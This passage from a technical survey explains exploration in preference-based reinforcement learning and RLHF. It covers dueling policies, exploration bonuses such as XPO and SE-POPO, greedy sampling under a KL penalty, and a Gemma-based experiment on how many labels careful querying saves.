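A learner could instead choose both trajectories. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) apply the idea behind Maximum-Informative-Pair to whole policies. Their learner considers the policies that could plausibly be the best and runs the two whose difference in expected return is most uncertain. If the learner doesn't know the environment, it gives each policy a bonus for visiting states and actions the learner has rarely tried, so a single score covers uncertainty about both preferences and where actions lead.

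The reward can depend on a whole trajectory, for example on whether a robot ends where it started. The best policy may then need a memory of what has happened so far. Regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, and its main term includes κ = 1/α.

Finding the pair is the difficult part. Ordinary reinforcement learning can build a good policy step by step because the return is a sum of rewards. Uncertainty about a difference in returns isn't such a sum, since one step may cancel the uncertainty that another adds. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the search is intractable even in small tasks with a known environment.

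### Random rewards and fewer questions

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace this search with a random draw:

1. Fit a reward function to the labels so far.
2. Draw another reward function at random around it, with more variation where the labels say less.
3. Train a policy on the drawn reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Run the new policy and the previous one, and ask which trajectory is better.

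This is a form of Thompson sampling. A version that draws rewards around zero, and so ignores the current estimate while exploring, needs about κd³/ε² rounds to come within ε of the best policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give P2R's bound as κ²d³/ε². When returns span 10, κ is about 22,000 and κ² is about 490 million, as shown in the table. The new bound is much lower, but still far beyond any realistic labelling budget.

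The practical version of the method queries raters in batches. It collects pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would double the determinant of the information matrix. It then uses D-optimal design to choose which pairs to send to raters, and stops choosing once labelling the chosen pairs would give a determinant at least as large as labelling every collected pair once. Raters can label a whole batch in parallel.

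This was tested on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, with preferences generated from the simulator's own reward. Each of 30 rounds produced five pairs of 150-step trajectories, so there were at most 150 queries, whereas ordinary PPO used the true reward 4,915,200 times. Over ten runs, all versions performed about as well as ordinary PPO, and the version with D-optimal design did best with the fewest queries.

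The saving is smaller than that contrast suggests, because reading a simulator's reward takes no effort and the preference learner also needs a predicted reward at every step of practice. The preference learner made 900 PPO updates, while the ordinary learner appears to have made 50. The task is also easy, so the result is little evidence about tasks where good behaviour is hard to find.

### Drawing an environment as well as a reward

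Dueling Posterior Sampling also draws its model of the environment at random. The learner keeps one posterior over where actions lead and another over rewards (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). It draws two guesses from each, works out the best policy for each pair of guesses, runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory is better. If the guesses differ about where a door leads or how much the person likes the room behind it, the policies may differ too, and running them tests the guesses.

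*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to the case where only the final policy matters, so poor trajectories during learning are not penalized. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts with a fixed set of earlier comparisons. It weights these by how well the rater knows the true reward and how consistently the rater acts on that knowledge.

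On two standard tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, PSPL had lower regret over five runs than Dueling Posterior Sampling and the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. PSPL started with 1,000 earlier comparisons. Dueling Posterior Sampling also had earlier data, but the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues had none, so the comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is fairer. More earlier comparisons and more competent simulated raters both reduced PSPL's regret.

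The theoretical guarantee looks too strong. Its bound on regret shrinks exponentially with the number of earlier comparisons, and for a task with 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is near zero after 200 comparisons by an expert. Those comparisons record 4,000 steps, an average of one for each combination of state and action, which is too few to learn where actions with uncertain outcomes lead.

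### Training several different policies

With neural networks, the hard part is representing the learner's uncertainty. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) found that policies trained on separate members of a reward-model ensemble behaved much alike and performed about as well as QPA, which trains one policy on one reward estimate and draws its queries at random from recent behaviour. A P2R-style rule based on such an ensemble could therefore end the queries too early.

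PB² produces variety directly, using three policies trained on one shared reward model. The anchor policy only maximises the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus when a separate network can identify from the current state which policy is acting. They lose the bonus if their predicted return falls below 90% of the anchor's, so they can't earn it by behaving differently but performing poorly. After each update to the reward model, PB² suspends the bonus while the policies adjust.

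Driss and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks with very few labels. Each figure is the mean true return over five runs, and higher is better:

| Method | 2D navigation, 4 labels | 2D navigation, 10 labels | PointMaze, 8 labels | PointMaze, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −127 | 19 | 146 |
| QPA | −406 | −112 | 31 | 111 |
| Separate reward models | −321 | −116 | 30 | 107 |

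PB² did best in the first and last columns but worse than both alternatives in the other two. Returns varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 165 for QPA in the first column, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

PB² had its clearest advantage with noisy raters. The simulated rater answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. With this rater, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task, compared with 400 for QPA. The two methods were about equal when the rater made no such errors. Abdelkareem and colleagues report a similar weakness in older methods, which worked well only when simulated raters made no mistakes. Human raters may have trouble with different comparisons, such as when two clips look alike or differ in too many ways at once.

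### Whole trajectories, segments or single steps

The choice of what to show the rater matters as much as the choice of policies. Abdelkareem and colleagues note that comparing single actions is hard because the expert must know where each action eventually leads. Whole trajectories show the outcome but take longer to watch. In ten minutes, a rater can compare one pair of five-minute runs, which gives at most 1 bit of information, or 60 pairs of five-second clips, which give up to 60 bits.

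Comparing whole trajectories also creates a credit assignment problem, since one label doesn't show which steps made the difference. Suppose raters prefer a run with three parcels and one bump to a run with one parcel and no bumps 73% of the time. The reward gap is then 1, so two parcels add 1 more than a bump subtracts. A parcel could add 1 and a bump subtract 1, or a parcel could add 3 and a bump subtract 5. If two other runs deliver the same number of parcels but one has an extra bump, and raters prefer the cleaner run 73% of the time, a bump must subtract 1. The learner can separate the effects of different events only if its trajectories combine them in different ways and the same event has the same value wherever it occurs.

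*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains a policy from comparisons of trajectory segments, without a reward model. The segments have equal length but don't have to start from the same state, and several raters compare each pair. The algorithm converts the share of raters who prefer one segment into a gap between the two, then makes the actions in the better segment more likely. If every rater agrees, the formula gives an infinite gap, so an implementation needs to limit its size.

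Segments should be neither too short nor too long, according to a proof that assumes a rater adds up the rewards in a segment and guesses how well the policy will do afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guess has a weight of 0.91 after a 10-step segment and 0.37 after a 100-step one, so errors in the guess matter more when segments are short.

Long segments cause a different problem, which is that a few of them can dominate the update. To reuse trajectories from an older policy, SP3O multiplies together the ratios of new to old probability for every action in a segment. If each ratio is 1.1, the product is 2.6 after 10 steps and 117 after 50. The algorithm caps the ratios to limit this. In a small test, results were worse when segments were too short or too long.

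Short clips also reduce saturation, but only if raters judge just what the clips show. If they also consider what they expect to happen afterwards, two short clips can still differ in value as much as two whole trajectories.

### How people judge a segment

Researchers disagree about whether people add up the rewards in a clip or, as Knox and colleagues assume, judge its regret, the return lost through its decisions. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

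value of the first state − (rewards in the clip + value of the last state)

where a state's value is the best return available from it. Take a maze that costs one point per step, and two clips of two steps each. Robot A starts 2 steps from the exit and ends 4 steps away. Robot B starts 10 steps away and ends 8 steps away.

| What the rater judges | Robot A | Robot B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
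| Rewards in the clip | −2 | −2 | neither |
| Regret of the clip | 4 | 0 | B |
| Rewards plus expected future | −6 | −10 | A |

The last row uses the model of Assmus and colleagues without discounting, and assumes that both robots go straight to the exit afterwards. Robot A gets out sooner despite walking the wrong way, while Robot B makes better decisions but starts from a worse position. If both clips start from the same state and both models assume the best possible future, the last two rows always agree.

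Each model requires a different judgment from the rater. To judge regret, the rater must know what the best policy would do, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely when the rater isn't an expert. Assmus and colleagues prefer their model because the rater only has to guess how the robot on screen will continue. The models also differ in how they account for luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward but has made a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the reward or the decision, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

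*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed rewards. The fitted "reward" is then the negative of each step's regret, plus an unknown constant. It is highest for the best action in every state, so a policy can choose the highest-scoring action without planning ahead. But a learner that adds these scores over a whole run may go wrong. In the maze, a step towards the exit has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2, so if the constant is above 1, walking back and forth for ever gives the highest total.

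### Conversations and agents

A conversation is also a task with many steps. The state is the text so far, and the user's replies determine what comes next. Users' reactions to a clarifying question are unknown until the model generates one.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses one label to compare two complete conversations instead of collecting a separate label for every turn. It argues that only the complete conversation shows whether it reached its objective. For example, a tutor's question may look worse than a direct answer but lead to a better lesson. However, using one label for complete conversations brings back the credit assignment problem.

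DPO doesn't extend easily to this setting. In a single turn, the unknown term Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Over several turns, the implicit rewards add up to the true total minus a constant for the opening prompt and a term for luck, which is how much better the user's replies were than expected. Comparing two conversations cancels the constant but not the luck term, so a model could get credit because one user happened to mention the crucial fact. Assmus and colleagues say that methods like DPO extend only to tasks in which the result of each action is certain. This includes a coding agent whose tools always give the same output for the same input, but not a chatbot, because users can reply to the same message in different ways.

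The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several adaptations, including DMPO for agents and multi-turn versions of DPO and the related method KTO. More recent evidence is encouraging but indirect. Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O by fine-tuning a language model and controlling simulated robots. In both experiments it beat an online version of DPO and two other methods in most settings, and its advantage grew with task length. Agnihotri and colleagues cite multi-turn conversation as a motivation, but their test with a generative model used images. They treated the steps that turn noise into a picture as a trajectory, and no user replies between those steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues say that methods based on general preferences consistently beat scalar rewards in short interactions, but their own long tasks involved simulated robots.

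Software agents have an advantage over physical robots because a developer can save the state of a program halfway through a task, let the agent continue in two ways and ask which continuation is better. Both segments start from the same state, so the label concerns only what happened after the split. Conversations are harder to branch, since a person who has seen one continuation can't answer the other as if for the first time. The developer needs either a simulated user, whose reactions may be unrealistic, or two different people, whose replies may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

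## Deciding how much a language model must explore

A language model explores a little without any special method, because it samples its responses at random. If it answers the same prompt twice, a rater usually gets two different responses to compare. Online DPO relies on this randomness. In each round, the current policy generates two responses, a rater picks one, and training minimizes the DPO loss on all the labels collected so far.

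*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail. Its counterexample has one prompt and two responses. The better response is very rare under the reference policy, and the learner can't come to favour it without having drawn it. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy from the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value, where value means expected reward minus the KL penalty. The formula gives about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01.

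### Adding an exploration bonus

Three algorithms published at almost the same time in 2024, XPO, VPO and SELM, add an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round they look for the reward function r that maximises

ln(probability of the labels) + α × [V(r) − average of r under a calibration policy]

Here V(r) is the highest value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward, and α sets the weight of the bonus. Without the fixed baseline that the calibration policy provides, the learner could increase V(r) without limit by adding a constant to every reward, since this would not change how well r fits the preference labels.

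Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time, and nobody has compared the two. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and the reference policy is also the calibration policy. If both answers have a reward of 0, the bonus is 0. If the unusual answer has a reward of 1 and the plain one 0, V(r) is β ln Z = 0.1 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰), or 0.54, and the bonus is 0.53. The labels fit both cases equally well, so the learner assumes the second, which has the larger bonus, and its next policy gives the unusual answer 99.5% of the time. If that answer is bad, the next few labels will show it.

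XPO does this without a separate reward model. In DPO, β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y) − β ln Z, so its average over responses from the reference policy is the negative of the bonus. XPO therefore raises the bonus by adding one term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy.

XPO also changes the comparison sampler, the policy that generates the second response in each pair. Online DPO and VPO draw both responses from the current policy, whereas XPO draws the second from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can keep the learner from exploring properly, even when the reference policy covers good answers well.

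### Coverability and XPO's guarantee

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which measures how hard it is to sample everything that might matter. It is the smallest number C for which some single sampling distribution μ satisfies

π(y) ≤ C × μ(y)

for every response y and every policy π that the learner considers. In the two-response counterexample, drawing each response half the time gives C = 2. If the better response has a reference probability of one in a million, the same ratio with the reference policy in place of μ can reach a million. Coverability is low whenever a good sampling distribution exists, even if the learner doesn't start with it.

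Xie and colleagues prove that after T rounds, XPO's best policy falls short of the best achievable value by at most about

exp(2R) × √(C × ln N / T)

where R is the range of the rewards and N is the number of candidate policies. (This leaves out constants, smaller logarithms and a factor that grows in proportion to the reward range.) The bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β), so XPO avoids the failure of online DPO. But getting within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to exp(4R)/ε², and exp(4R) is 55 when R is 1 and 490 million when R is 5.

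The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the best policy is among the candidates and that the learner minimises its loss exactly. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as β shrinks. They add that VPO's guarantee covers only linear rewards, with a bound that grows exponentially with 1/β, and that SELM has no guarantee of this kind.

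### Comparing the wrong responses

Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the bonus can identify the right uncertainty while the sampler fails to reduce it. In their example, three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the calibration policy gives A a probability of more than half.

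VPO first draws two responses from the reference policy, and 4 times in 9 neither is A. In that case, the learner has no data comparing A with B or C. The bonus measures rewards relative to the calibration policy, which gives A most of the probability, so the most optimistic assumption is that A has the lowest possible reward and B or C a very high one. If rewards can range up to 1 and β is 0.1, the next policy gives A a probability below 1 in 22,000. The learner then compares B with C, or one of them with itself. Those labels carry no information about A, so the uncertainty that produced the bonus remains.

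Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable value up to round

½ × exp(r_max / β)

where r_max is the highest reward the learner considers possible. With r_max at 1 and β at 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, and the actual shortfall is at least 0.93. The result holds for any bonus weight α, so tuning the bonus doesn't help.

The example depends on a calibration policy that happens to favour the best response, because the bonus pushes down whatever that policy favours. The proof shows that VPO has no general protection against this, but it doesn't show that the problem is common.

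An obvious fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the labels concern the same gap as the bonus. XPO and SELM can be seen as doing this with the reference policy. Li and Yan's other example shows how this fails when the reference policy is weak. It has three responses, worth 0, 8 and 10. The reference policy almost always gives the one worth 0, and gives each of the others with probability 1 in 10,000. Against the response worth 0, the best response wins 99.995% of the time and the second-best wins 99.97% of the time. The learner soon learns that both are good, but it can go thousands of rounds without a label that distinguishes them.

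In general, the learner can stay at least 0.01 below the best value for a number of rounds equal to the smaller of κ and ½ exp(r_max), where 1/κ is the reference probability of each good response. The proof guarantees this failure only with probability 1/64. The shortfall can be much larger, about 0.93 if β is 0.1 and the learner splits its probability evenly between the two good responses. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which allows for a delay that grows exponentially with the reward range.

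### Letting the comparison sampler improve

Li and Yan's own algorithm keeps the bonus but lets the point of comparison move:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and ask a rater to compare them.
2. Refit the reward function, with the current policy as the calibration policy.
3. Compute the best policy for that reward function.

In the first example, suppose the current policy favours B and C. The bonus is now measured relative to B and C, so the most optimistic assumption is that A is excellent, and the next policy favours A. The learner then compares B or C, from the old policy, with A, from the new one, and the label shows whether A is better. In the second example, both policies soon favour the two good responses, so the learner compares these with each other.

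Li and Yan's bound on total regret over T rounds is

(τ + κ^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and ln T

κ and τ describe how far the reference policy departs from people's preferences. Whenever the odds of preferring one response to another are at least τ to 1, the reference policy must give the preferred response at least 1/κ of the other's probability. If κ is a million and β is 0.02, κ^β is only 1.3, and regret grows roughly as the square root of T. If β is 1 instead, κ^β is a million, and regret grows as T^(2/3). Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors necessarily makes regret grow faster with T.

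The theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and its bound includes the square of the number of responses as a factor. With 10,000 responses, that factor alone is 100 million. The paper has no experiments, so its main contribution is the diagnosis.

SE-POPO addresses the same problem for policies that share information between prompts. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to saturation. Responses from a much weaker sampler lose almost every comparison, as with P2R's fixed comparison trajectory, so the labels give little information about which of two good responses is better.

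SE-POPO therefore replaces the predicted reward in the bonus with the average predicted probability that the new policy beats the sampler. It also keeps the sampler fixed for a long interval, then replaces it with the policy learned during that interval. This divides a reward gap too large to measure directly into steps small enough to measure. Suppose that each interval lasts until the policy's win rate against the sampler is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. If the first sampler's responses have a reward of 0 and the best response has a reward of 10, the new policy must win at least 90% of the time, so its responses have a reward of at least 2.2. The new policy then becomes the sampler, and over the next four intervals the guaranteed reward rises to 4.4, 6.5, 8.4 and 9.4.

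Chen and colleagues prove that about R intervals are enough, and that the total number of labels needed to come within ε of the best reward is of order

d × R⁷ × ln N / ε²

where d is the number of features and N the number of candidate reward functions. When R is 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, compared with the 490 million in XPO's bound. When R is 10, the two factors are 10 million and 2 × 10¹⁷. Xie and colleagues had described the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, so this result corrects them. (GINOP and SI-CDB later kept such factors out of the main term of their regret bounds by choosing both options directly.)

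The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in the d features, although an appendix extends it to more general models. It also requires that β shrink faster than 1/√T, which almost removes the KL penalty, and that the best policy have a limited KL divergence from the reference. The version that Chen and colleagues trained omits part of the bonus because computing it would require slow extra sampling. The remaining part lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO's bonus does. Models trained with either method wrote slightly longer responses than those trained with DPO, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the bonus caused this.

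They also tested the sampler on its own by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and no bonus. A reward model served as the rater. After three rounds, the model trained on two responses from the current policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the model that used the reference policy as its comparison sampler. The average rewards were further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The printed table has these two figures the other way round, but the paper's main results and discussion fit this order.) The small difference in win rate is another case of saturation, because a 90% win rate against a weak model is a poor measure of how good the new model is. The test supports Li and Yan's worry about fixed references, though it used only one model and one reward model.

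### Why greedy sampling can work

The opposing results concern greedy sampling, which has no exploration bonus. The learner fits a reward function, computes the best policy under the KL penalty and uses that policy to collect the next label. Such pure exploitation is risky in an ordinary bandit.

The KL penalty makes it safer to do without deliberate exploration. As in Nash learning, it keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A response whose reward is underestimated therefore keeps some probability and will eventually appear again. Labels soon correct overestimates, because the responses involved appear often.

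The penalty also keeps regret low when the learner's errors are small. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that the regret of a round equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the best one. For example, if two responses have a reward gap of 1 and equal reference probabilities, and β is 1, the best policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. If the learner estimates the gap as 1.2, its policy gives the better response 76.9% of the time and the regret is 0.0037. If the estimate is 1.1, the regret is 0.00095. Halving the error divides the regret by about four, so regret is roughly proportional to the squared error.

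Wu and colleagues combine these two facts. Their algorithm draws the first response from the greedy policy and the second from the reference policy. After t labels, the squared error on responses like those already compared is of order 1/t. The bounded ratio carries this over to any candidate policy, at the cost of a factor that depends on β. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T. Without the KL penalty, regret is proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√t, and the total is of order √T. The result for the Bradley–Terry model is

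regret ≤ constant × exp(1/β) × d × ln(N T / δ)

where d is the eluder dimension, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Their bound for Nash learning has the same form. As in the work of Qi and colleagues, the regret counts only the first policy, so the cost of showing someone the reference policy's response is left out.

Kang makes an even stronger claim about a different measure, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. This measure suits a developer who only wants to know which response is best, whereas regret under the KL penalty keeps growing until the learner gets every probability right. Under two conditions, the expected total of this loss stays below a constant however long learning lasts. With a fixed set of comparisons between responses from the reference policy, the expected loss falls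 exponentially with the number of comparisons.

The main condition is a uniform margin, meaning that for almost every prompt, and under every reward function the learner considers, the best response must score higher than all others by at least some fixed amount. A reward function that ranks the wrong response first then differs from the true one by more than a minimum amount, so it predicts the labels measurably worse, and the chance that it still fits them best falls exponentially. The other, more technical condition is that the reward functions are continuous and form a compact set, which rules out unbounded rewards.

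The margin is a demanding condition for text, since two answers that differ by one comma have nearly equal rewards and so violate it. Kang replies that people can't reliably distinguish such small differences. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does lose little reward, but the proof still depends on the margin. The measure also assumes that the developer can find the top response among everything the reference policy might write, whereas best-of-N sampling searches only N responses.

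### The cost of a small KL penalty

The two sets of results are compatible, because the greedy bounds describe how regret grows with time and the objections describe what happens when β is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the quantities compare as follows:

| β | Online DPO can stay 1/8 short for | VPO can stay 1/2 short for | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 rounds | 240 million rounds | 490 million |
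| 0.02 | 260 rounds | 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 rounds | 1.3 × 10⁴³ rounds | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

According to Li and Yan, the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, were about 0.01 and 0.02. The regret of one round can't exceed 2 in this setting, so with β at 0.02 the greedy bound doesn't improve on that limit until the learner has collected more than 10²¹ labels. The bound's logarithmic growth is therefore little reassurance in practice. The factor in the bound depends on the range of the rewards divided by β, so a reward model with a wider range makes it even larger at the same β.

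Kang's constant has the same weakness, because for pairwise comparisons it contains exp(8B/β), where B is the largest distance of any reward from its average under the reference policy. If B is 0.5 and β is 0.02, this factor is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The exponential rate for a fixed set of comparisons doesn't contain it, because the labels in that setting already come from the reference policy. But the constants in that rate depend on the margin, which could be tiny.

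The simulations confirm that greedy sampling works when exploration is easy, but they don't test small values of β. Wu and colleagues used six responses and set β to 1, which makes exp(1/β) only 2.7. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus. Kang used the same kind of problem with β between 1/3 and 1, and the loss from choosing the top response stopped growing after about 100 rounds. The reference policy chose each of the six responses equally often, so every response had good coverage from the start. Kang also searched through 47 randomly generated problems to find one with a clear margin.

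An exploration bonus can avoid the exponential factor, at least when the learner observes rewards. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that for K options and a large enough β, every algorithm can suffer regret of order

(K/β) × ln(T β² / K)

and that an algorithm with a bonus, KL-UCB, matches this apart from logarithms. With ten options, β at 0.02 and a million rounds, the expression is about 1,800. The difficulty of the problem therefore grows in proportion to 1/β, and the factor exp(1/β) comes from the greedy method or from its analysis. For Nash learning, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the standard method, which explores only through its own policy updates, can also depend exponentially on the strength of the KL penalty. Adding explicit exploration removes that dependence.

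### When the reference policy covers good answers

The exponential factor describes the worst case, in which a very rare response is much better than all the others. The formula for the best policy shows how rare such a response can be and still matter. If its reference probability is p and it is better than the rest by Δ, it gets about half or more of the best policy's probability when

Δ ≥ β × ln(1/p)

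For a response with p at one in a million, the right-hand side is 1.4 when β is 0.1. This exceeds the reward range of 0 to 1, so the best policy would rarely give this response and the learner loses little by missing it. When β is 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.28, so a response whose reward is 0.3 higher is worth finding, but passive sampling would need about a million draws to see it once.

A developer who chooses a large β keeps the model close to the reference policy and gives up on finding rare answers, so greedy sampling is adequate. With a small β, the model can move far from the reference policy, and the developer has to judge whether there are valuable answers to find there. A well-trained model asked to rewrite an email probably produces a good answer every few attempts. Xie and colleagues are concerned with harder tasks, such as finding proofs that no one has found, where a model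 is unlikely to produce a correct answer by chance.

Counting exact responses also exaggerates the problem, because any particular long answer is very unlikely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under the sampling policy and under the best policy. For example, the reference may never produce the ideal polite refusal, but if its responses vary in politeness, raters' choices between them show that they prefer politeness. This measure can be far smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities, although in the worst case it is still exponential.

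Kim and colleagues study DPO in batches, each drawn entirely from the latest policy, with no exploration bonus. Once the batch size exceeds a threshold set by the coverage number C, each update produces a policy with better coverage, so the next batch is more informative. Reducing the error to ε takes about C × ln(1/ε) labels, whereas a learner restricted to pairs from the reference policy needs about C/ε² in the worst case. With C at 10,000 and ε at 0.1, that is 23,000 labels compared with a million, ignoring constants. The fast rate can't continue indefinitely, because each label carries limited information, and reaching very small errors takes on the order of 1/ε² labels however the learner chooses them.

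This result explains how passive sampling can do well in practice despite the counterexample of Xie and colleagues. In their example, the learner needs roughly C labels before the best response appears at all. Kim and colleagues assume that the first batch is that large and show that progress is then rapid. A developer can collect such a batch if C is a few thousand, but if C is in the billions, the learner needs a bonus or a different source of responses. Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler, based on a version of G-optimal design, that converges in two rounds and doesn't depend on C. It requires useful features and a way to produce the responses that the design selects, which is harder for text than for a fixed list of options.

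Greedy learning is riskier when nobody can collect new labels. If a fixed dataset covers the best policy's responses but hardly any others, a bad response that won its only comparison can get a high estimated reward. An online learner would correct the estimate by collecting more comparisons of that response, which an offline learner can't do. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) constructs a one-step problem in which greedy estimation fails with such coverage, although its learner observes rewards instead of preferences. The offline theorem of Wu and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring the data to cover every response the reference policy might write.

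Developers can roughly check coverage by drawing a few hundred responses to each prompt in a sample. If 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, 300 draws will include at least one good response 95% of the time. If none of the 300 is good, passive sampling will be slow on that prompt. The check can't reveal an unexpectedly good kind of answer that the model never produces.

### Basing the bonus on past comparisons

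The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO don't record which kinds of comparison raters have already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this record in an algorithm called DEPO. It represents each response by the average of the language model's internal activations, compressed to 512 numbers, and each pair by the difference z between its two responses. The uncertainty about a pair is

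width × √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z)

where V adds up z zᵀ over all past comparisons, plus a small starting value. Suppose there are only two features, length and formality, and the starting value is 1 for each. After 99 comparisons that differ by one unit in length and 3 that differ by one unit in formality, V has entries of 100 and 4. A new pair that differs by one unit in length has an uncertainty of 0.1 times the width, and one that differs by one unit in formality has 0.5 times the width. DEPO adds this uncertainty to the estimated reward gap when it calculates the bonus, so rarely tested differences look more promising.

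Zhang and colleagues' regret bound for diverse comparisons never grows more slowly than their general bound. They bound the regret in win probability at order d√T in general, and at order √(dT/γ) plus a further term when the comparisons are diverse, where γ measures how well the comparisons cover the least-covered direction. Because the paper also assumes that z has length at most 1, γ can't exceed 1/d, so the second bound is at least of order d√T. Both bounds contain a factor that is exponential in the size of the reward weights.

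The uncertainty term is also very small in the version that Zhang and colleagues trained. They scale it to about 0.02 for a typical pair and add it inside a logistic function. This changes the function's slope by at most 2%, so for most pairs the record of past comparisons hardly affects the update. DEPO collected slightly more varied comparisons than XPO and SE-POPO's method, but this term alone seems unlikely to have caused that.

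Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of comparison samplers and again got better results when both responses came from the current policy. After three rounds, the win rate was 92.5% with this sampler and 91.7% when one response came from the reference policy. Their average rewards for the reference sampler after two and three rounds (−4.09 and −2.63) are identical to those in the earlier test by Chen and colleagues, even though the training methods were different. The two tests may therefore not be independent evidence about the sampler.

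## Measuring how many labels careful querying saves

Experiments compare learning curves to estimate how many labels a method saves. If one method needs 20,000 labels to reach a given win rate and a baseline needs 200,000, the saving is 10-fold. Regret bounds describe how quickly learning improves in the worst case, but they don't show how many labels a developer would save on a real language model.

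A method can reduce the number of labels needed 10-fold even if it is only slightly better than the baseline at the same number of labels. Suppose the baseline's win rate rises by one percentage point each time the number of labels doubles. If a method's win rate is 3.3 points higher at the same number of labels, the baseline needs 3.3 doublings, or about 10 times as many labels, to catch up.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

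Google DeepMind reported a saving of this size in March 2026, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The prompts covered writing, coding, summarisation, maths and other common requests.

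A simulated rater answered the queries. This was a reward model trained on real human preferences and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one being trained. For each pair, it scored both responses, used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference in scores into the probability of preferring each one, and sampled its answer from those probabilities. The same simulator was used to calculate the win rate, which is the average probability, over the 1,000 evaluation prompts, that it prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

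The study compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects every label on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels at a time. After each round it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
- Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.
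- Information-directed exploration also updates after every 64 labels, but chooses which pair the rater sees.

### The update rule

Consider a response Y and another response Y′ to the same prompt. Each update in the online algorithms moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) × gradient of ln π(Y) − β × gradient of KL(anchor, π)

where p is the reward model's predicted chance that Y beats Y′. If p is 0.8, Y gets a signal of 0.3 + ε and becomes more probable. The algorithm also uses the pair in reverse order, which gives Y′ a signal of −0.3 + ε. The anchor is a running average of the policy's own parameters. It moves along with training, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes from the reference policy.

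The small positive number ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", prevents the win rate from collapsing. Without it, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate made the drop less severe, but both led to a weaker final model.

The paper doesn't explain why ε works, but one possible reason is that the two signals cancel exactly without it. An update can then lower the probability of both responses, as long as the loser's falls further, and the lost probability goes to text that the policy never samples. With ε at 0.05, the signals are 0.35 and −0.25, so on balance the update favours text that the policy already writes.

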